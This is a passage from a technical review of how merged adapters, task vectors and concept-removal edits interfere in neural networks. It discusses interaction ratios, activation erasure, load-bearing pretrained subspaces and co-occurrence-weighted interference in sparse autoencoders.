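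Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, a follow-up by the first author alone, traced the fall in the ratio to its denominator, the total change in the model's output. The training template activates both adapters strongly, so the merged model's output moves about 13 times as far from the unedited model's. Interference, defined at the start as the distance from the additive prediction, stays about the same or grows up to 2.5-fold.

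For the same reason, the ratio is a poor measure of damage. Under the training template, it was 0.003 for two merged adapters, 0.20 for four and 0.82 for six. The average drop in score was 0.056, 0.032 and 0.120, respectively. From two adapters to six, the ratio rose about 250-fold while the average drop roughly doubled.

### Predicting interference without angles

Before training adapters for summarisation and translation, Zhu and colleagues predicted that each would interfere more when merged with safety or instructions than when merged with maths. They compared each of the four safety and instruction pairs with each of the two maths pairs, and all eight comparisons came out as predicted when interference was averaged over six kinds of prompt. The comparisons reuse the same few adapters, so they are weaker evidence than eight independent successes. Of the 12 possible ways to assign the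 task labels, only the true one scored eight out of eight, which gives a *p*-value of 0.083. On maths prompts alone, only three of the eight comparisons came out as predicted.

These predictions came from earlier results with the four original tasks, not from geometry. Zhu and colleagues also examined the cosine between task vectors, the share of weights with conflicting signs, and the overlap between the singular subspaces of each layer. They report that these measures failed to predict interference for new pairs, but the paper doesn't print the correlations. Zhu gives one for the cosine, a rank correlation of 0.25 across nine new pairs. With so few pairs, the true value could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.8. The evidence against subspace overlap is even less well documented.

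Stronger evidence comes from merging two code adapters that differed only in their random seed. On code prompts, their ratio was 9.3%, higher than for code and safety, while a code vector merged with a random direction of equal length gave about 0.4%. Yet the average cosine between task vectors was only 0.018 higher for the same task than for different tasks. In a smaller Qwen model, that gap was 0.0045, which could easily be chance, but the two merges still differed by +6.2 points on code prompts.

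Related skills can therefore interact strongly even when the angles between their task vectors hardly show that they are related. Zhu and colleagues caution that merging two adapters for one task applies the same change twice, so some of the 9.3% may come from overshooting. But a developer who subtracts ten related topics would also apply similar changes repeatedly, and might not be able to see the risk from the cosines.

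### Erasing the part that doesn't add up

Zhu then looked for the source of the interference inside the model. At any layer, the non-additive part of the merged model's activation is

*I* = *h*(A and B) − *h*(A) − *h*(B) + *h*(unedited).

If the two edits shift the activation independently, *I* is zero. Zhu tested whether *I* causes the interference in the output by subtracting it from the merged model's activation at the last token of the prompt, in one layer at a time, and then running the remaining layers.

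For the merge of code and safety on code prompts, this reduced the interaction ratio by about 19% on average over five depths, but the effect differed sharply between early and late layers. Erasing *I* at layer 3 or 8 of 28 had no effect, while erasing it at layer 25 removed 56% of the interference. After erasure at layer 8, *I* returned to 99% of its original length by the end of the network, in almost the same direction. The later layers still contain both edits, so they produce the same non-additive part again, much as rectifiers turn even perfectly balanced cross-talk into drift. A forecast based on one layer would miss this regrowth.

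The direction of the subtracted vector mattered a great deal. Shifts of the same length as *I* but perpendicular to it made the interference worse, as did shifts computed for a different prompt or pair of tasks.

The length of *I* explains much less. Within single layers, the code and safety merge generated at most 1.9 times as much new non-additivity as the code and maths merge, but erasing *I* reduced its interaction ratio by 14 to 337 times as much, depending on the training run. The highest figure involves division by a number close to zero. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because by the late layers the accumulated *I* was 2.4 times as long for code and safety. But a difference in length alone can't explain why erasing *I* at layer 25 lowered the interference by 56% in one merge and raised it by 8% in the other. The effect depends on how *I* lies relative to the directions that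 the remaining layers turn into output, which is also the idea behind decision coupling.

None of this made the merged models work better. The merges of two adapters had little damage to repair, so Zhu repeated the test on a merge that had collapsed. Adding six adapters, each at 1.5 times its normal strength, had cut the code score from about 0.9 to 0.40, 0.19 and 0.67 in three training runs. Erasing *I* near the output changed none of these three scores.

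That edit acted only once, before the model began its answer, so the non-additive part could form again at every new token. Zhu therefore also erased it at every token and at up to three late layers. The model still failed, with scores between 0.25 and 0.39, even though the activations at those layers were now exactly what the six separate shifts add up to. In a 7-billion-parameter model with three adapters at double strength, erasing *I* recovered at most 4% of the loss. Reducing the strength of the adapters did restore performance.

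The collapse therefore came from the sum of the individual shifts, not from any interaction between them in the activations. This resembles the example of ten perpendicular topics that together erase translation without interfering with each other. Losses in score may still not add up, as they didn't for the robot policies. Zhu doesn't report how each of the other five adapters alone affects the code score, so we can't tell whether adding up those losses would have predicted the collapse.

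Adding up the activation shifts would have predicted the collapse that Zhu studied, and the same approach might predict the damage from removing many concepts. A developer could apply each of ten edits separately, record how it shifts the late activations on texts about arithmetic or translation, add up the ten shifts and run the last layers on the result. This takes ten trial edits, as many as adding up the damage from each edit alone, but it accounts for thresholds in the final layers. Zhu used the summed shifts to find the cause of a known collapse and didn't test whether they could predict one.

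Comparing ways of merging the same six adapters also separates interference from damage. The table gives averages over the three training runs. The last column is the average distance between the merged model's hidden states and those of the separately fine-tuned models.

| Method | Code score | Interaction ratio | Hidden-state distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIES | 0.84 | 0.93 | 26.7 |
| Trimming small entries only | 0.73 | 0.77 | 31.2 |
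| Plain addition | 0.42 | 0.64 | 38.1 |
| DARE | 0.18 | 0.68 | 44.7 |

The method that preserved the code score best had the highest interaction ratio, partly because each method had a different additive prediction. When Zhu used one common prediction for all four, their ratios were almost identical. Hidden-state distance ranked the methods correctly, and did so again in the 7-billion-parameter model. But the comparison covered only four methods, and researchers can measure this distance only after merging. Cao and colleagues' version avoids the second limitation by comparing the fine-tuned models before they are merged.

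### Skills that rest on weights no edit has changed

Fine-tuning barely changes the parts of a pretrained model that already do some of a task well, so the task vector hardly shows them. In *PACT*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026; not the Shi and colleagues who reviewed superposition) call these parts load-bearing walls. Another edit can damage them even if the two task vectors are perpendicular.

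Researchers looked for directions that CLIP image classifiers depend on. For each pretrained weight matrix, they took the 15 input directions that it amplifies most and removed their components along the task vector's eight main input directions. This left a subspace that the pretrained layer uses heavily and that fine-tuning barely changed. Deleting this subspace from the fine-tuned models cut accuracy on traffic signs from 99.9% to 1.9%, while deleting a random subspace of the same dimension left accuracy at 99.9%.

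Across the 18 datasets with printed results, deleting the load-bearing subspace caused an average loss of 80 points, about 46 times the 1.7 points lost by deleting the random one. The paper's headline figure of 458 times is the average of the ratios for the individual datasets, which range from 13 to 3,104 with a median of about 86. The largest ratios occur where the random deletion caused almost no loss.

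Even the smaller figure doesn't show that the subspace is specific to a task. The random subspaces were chosen to avoid the 15 strongest pretrained directions, and deleting the strongest inputs to every layer might ruin any skill. Averaged over layers, the subspaces found for different tasks have overlap scores above 0.91, so most of what Shi and colleagues deleted was common to all tasks. A fairer control would be to delete the subspace found for one task from the model fine-tuned for another.

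They also measured how much of other tasks' edits lies in a task's load-bearing subspace. Averaged over layers, 4% to 11% of another task's main update directions lie in it, measured by squared length, compared with about 2% expected by chance in a layer with 768 inputs. The highest value is 48%, in one layer of the first block. These percentages are shares of the update, because the formula divides by the number of update directions, although the paper describes them as the part of the load-bearing subspace that the other task destroys. As a share of the 15 load-bearing directions, the 48% would be about 26%.

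A second experiment gives a rough estimate of how much this damage reduces accuracy. For 16 pairs of tasks, Shi and colleagues selected weights that met three conditions: fine-tuning on task A had barely changed them, task A's loss was sensitive to them, and the changes from fine-tuning on task B were concentrated in them. After merging the two task vectors, they reset only these weights, between 1% and 3% of the total, to their pretrained values. Merging had lowered task A's accuracy by 4.4 points on average, and the reset recovered 0.6 points. By this test, damage to weights that task A had barely changed accounts for about a seventh of the drop in accuracy.

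PACT, the method named in the title, removes from each task vector the components that act on the other tasks' load-bearing subspaces. With eight tasks on a mid-sized CLIP model, it reached 85.5% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for plain addition. A simpler version that protected only the 15 pretrained directions reached 76.2%, so most of the gain must come from something else. Each task's load-bearing subspace is a slightly tilted version of those 15 directions, and the tilts differ along the tasks' own update directions. Together, the seven other tasks' subspaces can cover up to 71 directions, including most of those tasks' main updates. PACT therefore also makes the task vectors more orthogonal to each other, as TSV-Merge does, which may explain much of its success.

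This blind spot matters more for concept removal than for merging, because the abilities a developer wants to keep, such as arithmetic and translation, mostly come from pretraining and have no task vector. Fine-tuning the model on translation would produce one, but it would mainly record what the model still had to learn. Even exact measurements of the angles among ten removal edits therefore give no information about where translation lies in weight space.

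### Concepts that overlap but rarely meet

Angles between concept directions have a different limitation, because two overlapping concepts disturb each other only when both are present. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, build this into a measure for sparse autoencoders. For two dictionary directions, they define the effective interference as

ρ × π × *M*,

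where ρ is the cosine between the directions, π is the share of tokens on which both concepts are active, and *M* is the average product of their strengths on those tokens. Two concepts 60 degrees apart that never occur together score zero. A pair at 87 degrees scores about 0.02 if both are active on every tenth token with a strength of 2.

The experiments used autoencoders trained on the activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Each autoencoder has 16,384 directions, about 40 of which are active on each token. If all the directions are in use, an average pair is active together on only about six tokens in a million, so most of the overlaps between directions almost never matter.

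During training, the average squared cosine rose while the squared effective interference fell from an early peak. Training appears to separate mainly the pairs of features that often occur together and let the others overlap. This might help explain why Miller and colleagues gained so little from making features more orthogonal. They penalised every cosine equally, so much of the penalty may have gone into separating features that rarely occur together.

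The angles also depend on the design of the autoencoder. Some designs use the same direction to detect a concept and to write it back into the activation. In the strictest of these, concepts that are often active together ended up nearly perpendicular. When Costa and Tolooshams allowed separate directions for detecting and writing, many such pairs had overlapping writing directions, while the detecting direction of one concept barely responded to the other. Different autoencoders could therefore give different overlaps for the same pair of concepts in the same model, so a threshold for safe overlap calibrated with one autoencoder may not hold for another.

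How much co-occurrence matters for collateral damage depends on the edit. Setting a concept's strength to zero in the autoencoder changes the activation only when that concept is present, so it can disturb a neighbour only on texts that involve both. An orthogonal projection removes ρ² of the neighbour's squared length on all texts, including those without the removed concept. The angle is therefore enough to calculate the loss under projection, but predicting damage from the more selective edit also requires knowing how often the concepts occur together. Effective interference describes how the autoencoder rebuilds activations. Costa and Tolooshams don't claim that it predicts a model's behaviour, and they didn't remove any concepts.

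### Assumptions and the measurements that test them

The table lists the assumptions that these experiments call into question. The measurement in the first row requires the combined edit, while the one in the last row needs only the original model.

| Assumption | How it fails | Measurement that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Two edits interfere equally on all inputs | The same merge is far from additive on code prompts and nearly additive on maths prompts | Distance from the additive prediction, for each kind of prompt and each format |
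| A longer shift in the activations does more harm | Later layers rebuild some shifts, and the effect of others depends on their direction | Change in the output when a shift of fixed length is applied at different layers and angles |
| Edits that don't interact do little damage together | A merged model stays broken after the interaction has been erased | Sum of the single edits' activation shifts on retained texts, passed through the last layers |
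| Task vectors show what a skill depends on | Skills also rely on pretrained directions that fine-tuning left alone | Response of each planned weight change to activations from texts that use the skill |
| Every overlap between concepts matters equally | Most overlapping concepts are almost never active together | How often, and how strongly, both concepts are active on real texts |
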